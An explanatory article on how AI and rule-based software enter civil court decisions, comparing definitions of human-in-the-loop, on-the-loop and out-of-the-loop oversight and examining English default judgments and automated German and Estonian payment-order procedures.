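# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop decision-making with AI in civil courts

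## How a civil case is decided and where software can enter

Civil courts settle disputes over unpaid debts, broken contracts, injuries, rent and the ownership of goods. They order payment, the return of property or some other remedy, and do not aim to punish the loser. Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. When the software is closely involved in the decision itself, two basic arrangements are possible. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no output of the system takes effect until a human, normally a judge, has decided on it in that case. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, the system's decision takes effect with no human acting in the case, though a human may enter later if a party asks. There are also intermediate arrangements. The article *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* distinguishes more bluntly between AI that supports the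 judge and AI that replaces the judge.

Where software can enter a civil case depends largely on the decision involved. A single lawsuit involves many decisions, and people other than judges already make a good number of them.

### The course of a money claim

The most common civil case is a claim for money. In England and Wales, money claims made up 85% of the 454,000 claims that reached the County Court between October and December 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). This section uses County Court procedure as its example.

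A case begins when the claimant fills in a claim form, on paper or online. Card issuers, utilities and debt collection firms, which sue in bulk, send their claims to a central processing centre. Court staff take the fee, seal the form and issue it. Nobody looks into the merits at this point. The defendant then receives the form with a response pack, a step called service, and has 14 days to respond. The defendant can pay, admit the debt and ask for time, dispute all or part of it, or do nothing (Ministry of Justice, *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly*, 2025).

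If the defendant disputes the claim, both sides supply more information and a judge assigns the case to a track, mainly by value and complexity. Claims up to £10,000 usually go to the small claims track, where a hearing takes about an hour and people can manage without a lawyer. Claims between £10,000 and £25,000 get a trial of no more than a day. Larger or more complicated claims involve more preparation and often a longer trial.

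The parties produce the evidence, which may include contracts, invoices, messages, witnesses and sometimes an expert. At the hearing the judge decides whose account is more probable, applies the law to it and gives judgment with reasons. A party generally needs permission to appeal. The appeal judge considers whether the decision was wrong or the procedure seriously unfair, usually without hearing the witnesses again.

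If the loser does not pay after judgment, the creditor has to choose a method of enforcement, such as a warrant that lets bailiffs take and sell the debtor's goods, an order for deductions from wages, or a charge on the debtor's property. Issuing a warrant is mostly paperwork for court staff, but a dispute about it goes back to a judge.

### Parties who settle and parties who stay silent

The parties have more control over a civil case than criminal procedure allows. They choose what to claim, what to admit and which evidence to bring, and the judge mostly decides only the dispute they present. They can also end the case by agreement at any time. UNIDROIT's *Model European Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022), a template from an intergovernmental institute for private law, make it a duty to co-operate in seeking a settlement, both before and after proceedings begin. In the master's thesis *Civil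 Justice in the Age of AI*, Deputat (2025) argues that this party autonomy makes AI more feasible in civil courts than in criminal ones. The argument has some force where both sides take part, but in most cases that end in a judgment, one side does not take part.

Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that the County Court received 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the current statistics began in 2009. Of these, 245,000 were for less than £500. The ministry's likely explanation for the rise, according to the same article, is claims over parking on private land. Courts gave 368,000 judgments in the same three months, and 94% were default judgments, meaning that the defendant had not answered in time. Defendants contested 82,000 claims and 12,000 went to trial, the Law Gazette (2026) reported. There were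 nearly 48 new claims for every trial, although most of those trials arose from claims made the year before. The quarter's 362,663 newly registered judgments in England and Wales had a total value of £753 million, or about £2,100 each, according to Registry Trust's *Statistics Book Q2 2026* (2026).

So the typical civil judgment is a default judgment, and it matters what a court checks before giving one. The English rules on the subject, *Part 12 Default Judgment*, require the court to satisfy itself of four things:

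- the claimant has served the details of the claim on the defendant, for which a certificate of service on the file is enough;
- the time for a response has passed without one;
- the defendant has not paid;
- the defendant has not admitted the whole debt and asked for time to pay it.

None of the conditions on the English list concerns whether the defendant owed the money. German law adds a legal test, under which a court may give default judgment against a defendant only if the claimant's account, if true, would justify the claim. Applying this test takes some knowledge of law, whereas the English list requires only checking the file and the dates.

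A defendant who learns of the judgment too late can ask the court to set it aside. Several European systems also have payment orders, which a court issues on the creditor's application alone. These orders become enforceable if the debtor does not object.

### Who acts as the court

Under the English rules, a judge may perform any act required of "the court" unless another provision says otherwise. Part 2 of those rules, which the Ministry of Justice publishes, also lets a court officer, meaning any member of the court staff, perform acts "of a formal or administrative character". An officer in doubt can first refer the matter to a judge. Default judgment for a fixed sum counts as administrative. A request for judgment against the Crown must go to a judge, which implies that an ordinary request need not. If the defendant is a child, the claimant must make a formal application with evidence,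 and the court must appoint someone to act for the child. If the amount has not been decided, the court enters judgment and then refers the file to a judge for directions, according to the court form *Request for judgment by default*.

The legal adviser, a qualified lawyer on the court's staff, ranks between the officer and the judge. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 2E* lists 22 kinds of matter that a legal adviser may decide, such as a defendant's first request for more time to file a defence (up to 28 extra days). Legal advisers decide without a hearing. Any party then has 14 days to ask a District Judge, who handles much of the County Court's routine work, to reconsider the decision, and need not give a reason. This is a small-scale example of review on request, in which a human lawyer makes the first decision that some reformers would have software make.

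American federal courts have long argued about the same boundary. Rule 55 of their civil procedure rules says the clerk "must" enter default judgment when the claim is for a definite sum and the defendant has not appeared. *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024) traces that wording to a 1935 committee meeting, where members gave many of the arguments now used for automated decisions. The chair, William Mitchell, argued that it would save a judge five or ten minutes per case. George Wickersham agreed that a judge used no more judgment in such cases than a clerk did, and added that "the defendant retains a remedy", because the defendant could ask the court to reopen the case.

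Yet many courts did not follow the rule. Lee and Cantone, who work for the federal courts' research centre, found that more than half of the 94 federal districts depart from it: 34 send every request for default judgment to a judge, and in another 18 the clerk's office almost never enters one. One reason is that the clerk's task is less mechanical than it looks. A legal dictionary they cite defines a ministerial act as one involving "obedience to instructions or laws instead of discretion, judgment, or skill". But the file may not show that the parties are negotiating a settlement, and one judge told the researchers that she reviews requests herself because service is so often the problem. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) has since approved for public comment an amendment under which the clerk "may either" enter the judgment or refer the matter to the court. The Advisory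 Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) defends the change on the ground that it matches what many districts already do.

### Written rules, learned models and language models

A court could handle default requests with rule-based software, in which a programmer writes the four English conditions as instructions. If the file holds a certificate of service, the time to respond has run out, the file holds no defence, and any remaining condition is met, the program enters judgment for the sum claimed, less any payments, plus costs. The same file always gives the same result, and anyone who can read the code can work out that result in advance. The program can also report exactly which condition failed. Clerks in the Central District of California already give similar reasons on a standard form, as Lee and Cantone describe, such as no proof of service on file, a name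 that does not match the complaint, or a response period that is still running.

Such a program can go wrong through its drafting or its inputs. Whoever turns a legal rule into code has to settle doubts about what the rule means, and the program will accept a false certificate of service as easily as a busy clerk would.

A machine-learned system contains no such list of conditions. Its developers feed past cases and their outcomes into a training process, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit those outcomes as well as possible. For a new case, the system produces a prediction, such as an 80% chance that a court would uphold the claim. Nobody wrote the rule behind this prediction, and often nobody can state it. Developers can test the system on cases they have, but a lawyer cannot inspect it to work out how it will treat an unusual case, and retraining it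 on newer cases may change the answer. The system also absorbs the faults in the past decisions used to train it.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are learned systems that produce text. They can summarise a file, answer a legal question or draft a whole judgment. They commonly choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A language model can also generate well-written legal reasons for almost any result, but those reasons come from the same process as the result and may not describe what led to it. In June 2024 a Dutch court, the Rechtbank Gelderland, openly used ChatGPT to estimate the lifespan of solar panels and the price of electricity when it assessed damages. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* reports commentators' objection that the answers came without identifiable sources. The judge still made the decision,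 but relied on figures that the parties would have had trouble tracing.

Objections to "robot judges" tend not to distinguish rule-based software from learned models. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, for instance, faults fully autonomous systems both for their "pre-programmed logic" and for being opaque "black boxes". Rigidity is a fair complaint against rule-based software, but a court can publish how that software works. The complaint about opacity applies to learned models, which are much more flexible. A system may also combine the two, using a language model to read the date of service from a scanned letter and a written rule to count the days. The count can then be fully explained, but it may still be wrong if the model misread the date.

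Software of all these kinds can enter at almost any stage. The same article cites a European count of 125 AI and other digital justice tools being used or tested. The uses it describes include routing new cases, transcribing and translating, finding precedents, calculating penalties, drafting judgments and removing names before publication. Most of these formally leave the decision with the judge, but they can still do harm, since a small error in translating a witness can change who wins.

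### The guarantees of a fair civil trial

In Europe, the main legal standard for all of this is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It covers genuine and serious disputes over civil rights and obligations, and promises a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights, which sits in Strasbourg, arranges its case law under these guarantees in its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024):

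- People must have access to a court that is practical and effective.
- The tribunal must have its basis in law.
- It must be independent of the government, of parliament and of the parties.
- It must be impartial, in the judge's own mind and to an outside observer.
- Under adversarial procedure, each party may know and answer everything put before the court to influence its decision.
- Under equality of arms, each party may present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other.
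- The court must treat evidence fairly, including witnesses and expert opinions.
- It must give reasons for its decision.
- The hearing must be public, with some exceptions, and so must the judgment.
- The case must end within a reasonable time.
- The state must see that final judgments take effect.

### Every case, some cases, or only on request

A civil justice system could require a human to decide every case, only some cases, or only those in which a party asks. English procedure already has something like each of these rules, with court staff in the role that software might take. A judge decides every contested trial, a court officer can deal with an unanswered claim for a fixed sum, and a legal adviser's ruling goes to a judge if somebody objects.

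Supporters of automation point first to delay. In the spring of 2026, the median small claim that went to trial took 41 weeks to get there, and the median larger claim took 55.9. Supporters add that a judge's time is expensive compared with a £300 parking charge, and that a single program would treat like cases alike, which hundreds of judges may not. Opponents reply that a judgment binds people because a person with lawful authority gave it. The Council of the European Union took that position in 2020, concluding that a human being must always make a court decision. Opponents also ask who would answer for a mistake, since control over outcomes could pass from judges to the engineers who build the system, and they doubt that software can recognise a case whose circumstances no rule or past decision covers. The two sides often have different cases in mind. Long waits are a problem for defended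 claims, where someone has to weigh evidence and the objections to automation are strongest. Unanswered claims are far easier to automate, but they already take up little of a judge's time, so automating them would do little to shorten the queue for trial.

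## How degrees of human involvement are defined

Suppose a civil court's software reads a case file and writes a complete judgment, which binds nobody until a judge approves it. In Deputat's thesis on civil courts, that judge is "on the loop". Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden University, draws a definition from the European Union's AI Act under which the same judge is "in the loop". Courts, regulators and software companies all use these terms, often without saying which definition they mean.

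### Definitions for AI in general

The best-known definitions come from the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces their wording. In the loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system"; in a court, a decision cycle would be roughly one ruling. On the loop means humans can intervene during the system's design and monitor it once it runs. In command means humans can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that this can include deciding not to use AI in a particular situation or setting how much discretion humans keep.

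Taken literally, the group's definition of "in the loop" is weak because it requires only the capability to intervene. A judge who could have stopped a judgment but never opened it would satisfy the definition. Deputat quotes it without the words "the capability for", which makes it look stricter than it is. Pinsent Masons paraphrases it as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which is different because a lifecycle includes design and training. The group also said that having a human in the loop is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". That is easy to accept for a system that makes millions of small decisions a day, but much harder to accept for a contested civil trial, which already has a judge.

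Fink's definitions are tighter. She takes them from Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow for human oversight, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Deputat quotes Fink as saying that when a person is in the loop, a "human needs to guide or validate every output before it can take effect". A person on the loop only monitors, and may intervene at any moment but does not have to. If the person does nothing, the output therefore takes effect only in the on-the-loop arrangement. The in-the-loop definition is still somewhat unclear, because "guide or validate" could cover a judge who wrote the instructions to the software and never read the answer. Fink also warns that the two arrangements can overlap in practice.

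Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, start from data protection law and ask whether human review comes before or after the output takes effect. If a human must review and validate the output first, the human is in the loop. If the output takes effect at once and a human reviews it later, at the request of the person affected, the human is out of the loop. Their examples come from a 2020 European Commission White Paper. Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, but a machine may reject a credit card application as long as a human can review the decision afterwards. The example of a human on the loop is a driverless car with a stop button, and they treat this arrangement as a variation on being in the loop.

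Another proposed type is "human back in control", in which the system stops itself under conditions fixed in advance, such as poor visibility for a driverless car. A court could similarly use a program that enters default judgments but hands the file to a judge whenever the defendant is a child.

Others use "out of the loop" for a process with no human at all. Lazcoz and de Hert mention this meaning in a footnote, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses a similar one, describing systems that work without direct human input or intervention. The difference is large for the customer with the gearbox, because this meaning, unlike the other, need not include a right to a judge.

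In machine learning, "humans in the loop" can also mean the people who correct a model during training and testing to improve its results. A company could therefore truthfully tell a court that its product has humans in the loop even if no human will look at any of the court's cases.

### Four levels for civil courts

Deputat found no agreed legal classification and proposed one for civil courts. She describes the levels in her introduction and again in her first chapter, in somewhat different words:

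- **Level zero.** AI takes no part in deciding the case, though it may do administrative work.
- **Level one, in the loop.** AI analyses case law, facts and evidence, and may draft parts of the decision. The judge keeps significant control over the evidence and takes an active part in writing the final text.
- **Level two, on the loop.** AI analyses all the material and proposes a complete decision for the judge to approve.
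- **Level three, out of the loop.** AI decides alone. Deputat considers this purely theoretical because the EU and the UK prohibit it, although some European courts already issue payment orders automatically.

The two versions differ most on level two. In the introduction, the judge monitors the whole process, can make corrections at any stage and "can approve" the draft. In the chapter, the judge "must review and approve or reject" it. Under the chapter's wording, no draft takes effect without the judge, which is Fink's test for being in the loop. The introduction doesn't make clear what happens to a draft that the judge ignores. If it lapses, the judge is in the loop by Fink's test, but if it takes effect anyway, the judge is on the loop.

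Fink looks at who performs the last act before the decision binds, while Deputat looks at how much of the intellectual work the software has already done. Deputat's distinction is reasonable, since writing a judgment and approving one are different tasks even if both end with the same signature. But her choice of label creates a problem, because most other writers use "on the loop" for a system whose judgments go out unless a judge stops them, and her scale has no clear place for such a system. Level two, in its stricter form, requires a judge's approval, and at level three no judge is watching.

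### Involvement or oversight

Deputat also prefers the term "human involvement" for judges over "human oversight", which most European texts use. She reasons that an overseer watches a process from outside, whereas a judge is a mandatory participant. Her argument is partly constitutional, because the judge exercises the authority of a separate branch of the state and cannot delegate it to AI. A court may hand over some tasks, but the judge must still take an active and substantial part in the decision. In her view, a merely supervisory role would put the guarantees of Article 6 at risk.

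She finds "oversight" too passive a word and arranges the terms by breadth, with oversight as a part of control and involvement as a narrower part of oversight. Other writers use the words differently. Fink defines oversight as the "involvement of a natural person in an algorithmic work process", which makes involvement the broader idea. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines that Deputat relies on, say that oversight counts as involvement only if it is more than a token gesture. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, sets a higher standard for oversight. For EDPS (2025), "meaningful" oversight is active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" oversight has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Somebody would have to measure the results to tell whether a court met that standard, because a description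 of the procedure would not be enough.

The vocabulary therefore does not settle the matter, but it rests on a useful distinction between deciding a case and supervising a system. The judge in the gearbox case can check whether the draft fits the evidence, but she cannot see from her own files that the software gives too little weight to reports from rival garages in repair disputes across the country. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, reaches a related conclusion about the AI Act, that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for judges in the loop alone. Banks proposes that judges stay involved, but in a different way. Deputat's level two mixes the two jobs, since its judge "monitors", although Deputat says a judge should not be reduced to monitoring.

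According to Leiden University (2026), Fink's chapter on Article 14 groups the law's requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. These can differ between systems with the same label. For example, a judge may have full legal power to reject a draft but little idea of how the software produced it, and thirty more drafts to review that morning.

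### Scales that follow the task

Another way to grade AI in court is by the task it takes over. The lowest level covers jobs before and after the decision, such as answering enquiries or putting a finished judgment into a template. The next level covers organising jobs during the case, such as transcribing a hearing or pulling dates out of documents. Above that, the software summarises evidence or case law. Further up, it detects things the judge had not noticed, such as a pattern in the data or a similar precedent, or predicts a result. At the next level it answers questions about the particular case, and at the top it drafts the decision, or drafts several and recommends one.

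The important step on this scale is summarizing, which is lower than the labels suggest. Transcribing and sorting, if done correctly, don't change the content of the file. A summary omits some of it, so the software has already selected what is relevant well before anyone proposes a result. Detection and prediction go further by adding information that was not in the file. These categories overlap, since a judge who asks the software enough questions about a case and pastes the answers together has obtained a draft.

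*AI Decision-Making and the Courts* (Bell, Bennett Moses and colleagues, 2026) is also organised around tools and areas of use. The Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration publishes this guide for judges, tribunal members and court administrators, and Deputat cites its 2022 edition for the term "out of the loop". The current version includes questions for people considering a tool, and relates the tools to open justice, accountability, equality before the law, procedural fairness, access to justice and efficiency. For a court manager assessing one product, this approach is probably more practical than a scale of human involvement.

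The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* includes filtering in a list of tasks, meaning that software selects the cases a human will consider. The commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria, gives the example of roadside cameras in New South Wales. AI selects images that may show a driver using a phone, and an authorised officer reviews them and decides whether to issue a penalty. Every penalty therefore has a human in the loop, but the officer never sees the images the software doesn't select, so the decision not to penalise those drivers is automatic. Similarly, if a court let software select the claims that need a judge, the decision not to send the other claims to a judge would be automatic.

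### Four questions in place of the labels

A single label such as "human-in-the-loop" combines several facts that can vary separately. Asking about each fact for each AI output is clearer, since one lawsuit may involve a summary, a prediction and a draft.

1. **Who forms the proposed outcome?** In a civil case this means who first works out which side should win and how much it should get. A judge who reaches a provisional view and then opens the software's draft is in a different position from one who opens the draft first.
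2. **Does it take effect without a human act?** One test is to imagine that the judge falls ill for a month. If judgments keep going out, the answer is yes. "Effect" needs some care here. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the White Paper speaks of an output becoming effective, while data protection law speaks of legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Software that puts a claim at the back of the queue may do real harm without ordering anything.
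3. **What does the human see?** It may be the whole file, a summary, a draft with or without the evidence behind it, an alert on a screen, or nothing.
4. **Can a party have a human afterwards?** If so, it matters who has to ask, how soon and at what cost, whether the creditor can enforce in the meantime, and whether the human starts afresh or only checks the machine's reasons.

The fourth question applies even when a human has taken part before the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that the human in the loop can be invisible to the person affected, because data protection law gives individuals no right to be told about that human or to contact them. By contrast, a party who dislikes an English legal adviser's ruling can ask for a judge to reconsider it.

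The table compares the definitions on the four questions. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the question. For Deputat's level two, the table uses the stricter wording.

| Definition | Who forms the proposed outcome? | Effect without a human act? | What does the human see? | Human afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, in the loop | Open | Open; a human must be able to intervene | Open | Open |
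| Expert group, on the loop | Software, by implication | Yes, by implication | The system in operation | Open |
| Expert group, in command | Open | Whoever is in command decides | The system's overall activity and effects | Open |
| Fink, in the loop | Software, perhaps with human guidance | No | Each output, if the human validates it | Open |
| Fink, on the loop | Software | Yes | The process as it runs | Open |
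| Lazcoz and de Hert, in the loop | Software, as support for a human | No | The output under review | Open |
| Lazcoz and de Hert, out of the loop | Software | Yes | The decision, once someone asks for review | Yes, on request |
| *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, out of the loop | Software | Yes | Nothing | Open |
| Deputat, level zero | Judge | No | The file | Open |
| Deputat, level one | Judge, with suggestions from software | No | The evidence and the software's analysis | Open |
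| Deputat, level two | Software | No | A complete draft | Open |
| Deputat, level three | Software | Yes | Nothing | Open |
| Scale by task, summary | Judge | No | A selection from the file | Open |
| Scale by task, full draft | Software | No | One or more drafts | Open |

Only one row in the table provides for the losing party to have access to a human after the decision. The column on what the human sees has more entries, but only three mention the case file or the evidence, and none of those three is for a system that drafts the whole decision. A definition can therefore require a judge to approve every draft without requiring her to read anything else.

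### The repair bill at each level

The gearbox failed again after three weeks, and a second garage would charge €600 to repair it. The file holds the invoice, the first garage's job sheet, the second garage's report and forty messages between the parties. In one message, the customer asked the first garage to take the car back and repair it, and the garage refused. If the law lets a customer deduct the cost of repairs only after giving the garage a chance to do them, the right judgment is €1,300. Without that message, it would be €1,900.

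At level zero, software gives the claim a number, translates a letter and later removes the names from the published judgment. The judge reads the forty messages, hears both sides and awards €1,300. Software can still do damage, because if it files the messages under the wrong claim number, the judge may never learn that they exist.

At level one, the judge asks the software to summarise the messages, and it reduces them to half a page. The summary includes the customer's complaint about noise and the parties' failure to agree, but omits the request for a repair. A judge who trusts it will award €1,900 in a judgment she has written entirely herself. She formed the outcome and nothing took effect without her, so she was in the loop by every case-level definition in the table. The problem becomes visible only when one asks what she saw. Suppose she then asks the software whether a customer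 who gave the garage no chance to repair may deduct anything. The software correctly answers no, but her question contains an error that came from the summary.

The software might also examine the photographs in the second garage's report and estimate an 80% chance that bad fitting caused the failure. Neither party put that figure forward, and the garage would want to respond to it.

In the case that opened this section, the software drafts the whole judgment and awards €1,900 because it overlooked or misunderstood the message. The judge must approve or reject the draft. This is level two in Deputat's scheme and in the loop in Fink's. If the judge goes back to the messages, she can correct the sum to €1,300, but if she reads only the draft, she will find a coherent account of a customer who never gave the garage a chance. The procedure is the same in both cases, so evidence, rather than a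 definition, is needed to show whether judges in that position check the messages or become rubber stamps, as critics predict.

With one rule changed, the draft becomes the judgment after 48 hours unless a judge stops it. On the judge's screen, the gearbox case is one line in a list of two hundred drafts, showing a name and a sum. By Fink's definition, this is human-on-the-loop. The software does the same work as before and the mistake can be prevented in the same way, but now the customer loses €600 if the judge does nothing.

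If the judge is out of the loop in Lazcoz and de Hert's sense, the software issues the judgment for €1,900 with a notice that the customer may ask for a judge. It is now up to him to start the review, so he has to open the letter, understand it and act in time. If he does, the review's value to him depends largely on whether the judge reads the forty messages or only the software's reasons, and on whether the garage can send bailiffs while he waits. If no human is involved at all, he cannot ask for a judge and owes €1,900.

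Being in command applies before the software proposes a result. The court's management could, for example, limit the software to undisputed claims, so the customer's statement that the work was defective would send the file to a judge. A person or program would still have to recognise the dispute, which is simple if the customer ticks the box marked "I dispute this claim" and harder if he writes only that the garage should come and listen to the gearbox.

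## Payment orders issued without a human decision

In Germany, the garage in the gearbox dispute could apply for a payment order instead of suing. The order becomes enforceable unless the customer objects. A computer at the court normally checks the application and produces the order without anyone there reading it first. This is the closest that working civil courts come to human-out-of-the-loop decision-making, and the Stuttgart local court has done it since 1982.

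### The German procedure step by step

The rules for this procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, begin at section 688 of the German Code of Civil Procedure. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order Germany*, a creditor can claim a fixed sum in euros, with no upper limit and without a lawyer. Creditors cannot use the procedure if they are claiming under a consumer loan with interest more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, if they still have to do something in return for the money, or if they do not know the debtor's address.

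1. The creditor fills in a compulsory form, on paper or electronically, naming the parties, the sum and the court that would hear the case if the debtor objected. A brief label for the claim is enough, and the creditor sends no evidence. Šijanski and Barber, in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, written in about 2006, describe a catalogue of 46 standard claims, in which repayment of a loan was number 4.
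2. The court's program checks the form. If it finds a gap or a contradiction that the creditor can repair, it produces a letter listing the defects, with a second form for the reply.
3. If the application passes, the program produces the order for payment and the court serves it on the debtor. The order includes a notice that the court has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money, and a form for objecting comes with it.
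4. The debtor has two weeks from service to pay or object.
5. If the debtor does neither, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, stating what the debtor has paid in the meantime. This second order has the force of a provisionally enforceable default judgment.
6. The debtor has two weeks from service of the enforcement order to object to that as well.
7. An objection to the first order blocks enforcement, but the case goes to a trial court only if one of the parties asks. An objection to the enforcement order sends it there automatically. The trial court then gives the creditor two weeks to set out the claim in full, as in any other lawsuit.

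The debtor can object using the form or a letter and does not have to give reasons. According to guidance from the Baden-Württemberg justice ministry on the website of the town of Gerlingen (Stadt Gerlingen, 2026), objecting is free and requires no documents, but if the creditor then sues, there will be legal costs and the court will decide who pays them. A late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued the enforcement order. If it has, the court treats the objection as one against that order.

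The gearbox customer could stop the order by sending a letter saying that he disputes the bill. The garage would then have to prove its claim before a judge, who could read the forty messages. If the customer does nothing, the garage gets an enforceable order for €1,900, although the right figure was €1,300. The program followed its rules correctly, because it never received the messages and did not need them for its task.

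### What the program checks and who is in charge

Section 689 of the code permits machine processing and requires the court to deal with such applications by the next business day. Section 703b lets the court issue machine-made orders under a printed seal, with no signature. Šijanski and Barber describe three groups of checks. The program tests whether the general conditions for the procedure are met, for example that the claim is in euros and that a company has named its proper representative. It also tests whether the application has reached the right court, and checks the application's form and content.

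A few of these checks concern the substance of the claim. If the creditor asks for more interest than the law allows, the program refuses the order. If the sum is unusually high for that type of claim, the program passes the file to a *Rechtspfleger*, a senior court officer who has legal training but is not a judge. The officer also takes over files the program cannot process and opens a paper file for them. Orders for service abroad were generally in this group when Šijanski and Barber wrote.

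All these checks are written rules, and the program was not trained on past cases. The procedure's long record is therefore good evidence of how rule-based software handles undisputed claims, but it provides little evidence of how a learned model would handle disputed ones.

Payment-order cases that the program does not send to a Rechtspfleger are more accurately called human-out-of-the-loop than human-on-the-loop. By Fink's definition, the Rechtspfleger is a human on the loop, because the officer formally remains in charge of every case and can ask for a printout of any file at any time. But the volume of cases makes that description hard to accept in practice. *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026) reports that courts in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, received 1,802,138 payment-order cases in 2025, or about 7,200 every working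 day.

The payment-order courts still employ people, and in Bavaria the state's court of audit (ORH) found far too many staff for a procedure with such advanced automation and falling numbers of applications. ORH's *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2024) records the justice ministry's reply that electronic messages had created new work, such as preparing data and resolving technical problems. The auditors found this odd, since a well-designed electronic procedure should process incoming messages with little help. They also noted that the section for foreign cases opened only 1.27 new files per employee per day in 2022.

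### Volumes and objections

Thirteen of the sixteen German states had automated the payment-order procedure when Šijanski and Barber wrote. All sixteen have now done so, and they apply essentially the same rules, according to *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren*, a brochure by the states' justice administrations (Justizverwaltungen der Bundesländer). Austria's code of civil procedure also allows automated data processing in its payment-order procedure (JUSLINE, *§ 250 ZPO*, 2026).

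German courts issued nearly 9.5 million payment orders in 2003, more than 90% of them automatically. The number later fell but is rising again. The national total rose in 2024 for the second year running, according to *Überschuldungsindex 2025* (Mantseris, 2025), a yearly index of household debt problems. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the number of payment orders in 2025 was 6% higher than in 2024 and 42% higher than in 2021. The state's local courts received 211,809 ordinary civil cases that year, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026), so payment orders outnumbered them by more than eight to one.

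Figures from Stuttgart imply that less than about a third of debtors stop an enforcement order by objecting, and the share is probably well below that. Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024) reports that the city's local court has processed about 30 million cases automatically since October 1982 and has issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application. Around two-thirds of cases therefore ended with an enforceable order against a debtor who had not objected to the initial payment order. The other third includes cases where the debtor objected, but also those where the debtor paid, the creditor gave up or the order never reached anyone.

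These numbers do not show why the others did not respond. Many presumably owed the money and had nothing to dispute. Some may not have opened the envelope, and an enforcement order looks the same in either case.

### Estonia and the "robot judge"

Estonia runs its procedure entirely online, through a payment-order department of Pärnu County Court. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order Estonia* gives the conditions as of January 2025. The claim must be for a sum of money under private law, already due, and no more than €8,000 including interest and other additions. Those additions may not exceed the main debt. The procedure excludes claims against a bankrupt debtor and most claims that do not arise from a contract.

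The creditor briefly describes the claim and lists the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit, but does not attach it. The court then sends the debtor a "proposal for payment". The debtor has 15 days to object, or 30 if the court served the proposal abroad, and again does not have to give reasons. An objection turns the case into an ordinary lawsuit, unless the creditor asked in advance for the case to end instead. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues a payment order, which the creditor can enforce immediately.

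A debtor in Germany who misses the first deadline gets a second chance to object and does not have to give reasons. In Estonia, the debtor can then only appeal on limited grounds. She has to show, for instance, that the proposal arrived too late through no fault of her own, that she had a good reason for not answering, or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

*Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* (Kalamees and Sein, 2020) describes an Estonian system in which a human normally made the order. Software checked much of the data, and an assistant judge, a court official without a judge's power to apply the law, dealt with the petition. Estonia had 32,403 order for payment cases in 2018. According to IDEAL, a guide to enforcing judgments across the EU, a judge, an assistant judge or the information system may now issue orders if the statutory conditions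 have been verified. The guide does not give the share that the system issues on its own, so Estonia's orders cannot all be counted as automated decisions.

Estonia's automatic payment orders are not evidence that software decides disputes there, because a debtor's objection moves the case out of the payment-order procedure and into an ordinary court. In 2019 a story spread around the world that Estonia was building a "robot judge" to decide small claims, but the plan that Estonian lawyers were discussing was narrower and concerned claims that debtors leave unanswered. Kalamees and Sein, both law professors at the University of Tartu, quote a 2019 description of the payment-order procedure as a "post office duty" that artificial intelligence might one day perform. They also mention an initiative to automate the procedure further and leave it to AI, which they oppose.

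Latvia also plans to introduce system-generated decisions in its national payment-order procedure, "based on simplified applications and basic data verification". In October 2025 a lawyer at its justice ministry described the plan to her Estonian counterparts and sought their advice (Rieksta-Liepiņa, 2025, *Urgent*). Her colleagues worried that "such decisions would not be made by a judge or any other person", and that this could cause trouble if one contained an error, even a typing mistake. They asked whether the Estonian system had ever generated a wrong order, whether the debtor would then appeal in the usual way, and whether Estonia could send a sample.

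Correcting mistakes in automatic payment orders is a practical worry. A judge who mistypes a sum can look at the file and recall what she meant. When a program issues the order, no judge has decided on the sum, and a mistake can be checked only against the application and the program's rules. The law therefore has to name somebody who can correct the order.

### Unfair terms that the court never sees

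The model has a more serious problem with consumer contracts. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair term in a business's standard contract does not bind the consumer. Because consumers often do not know this, a court hearing an ordinary lawsuit must check for such terms even if neither party raises the issue. A payment-order court receives the sum claimed and a short description, but often not the contract it would need to check.

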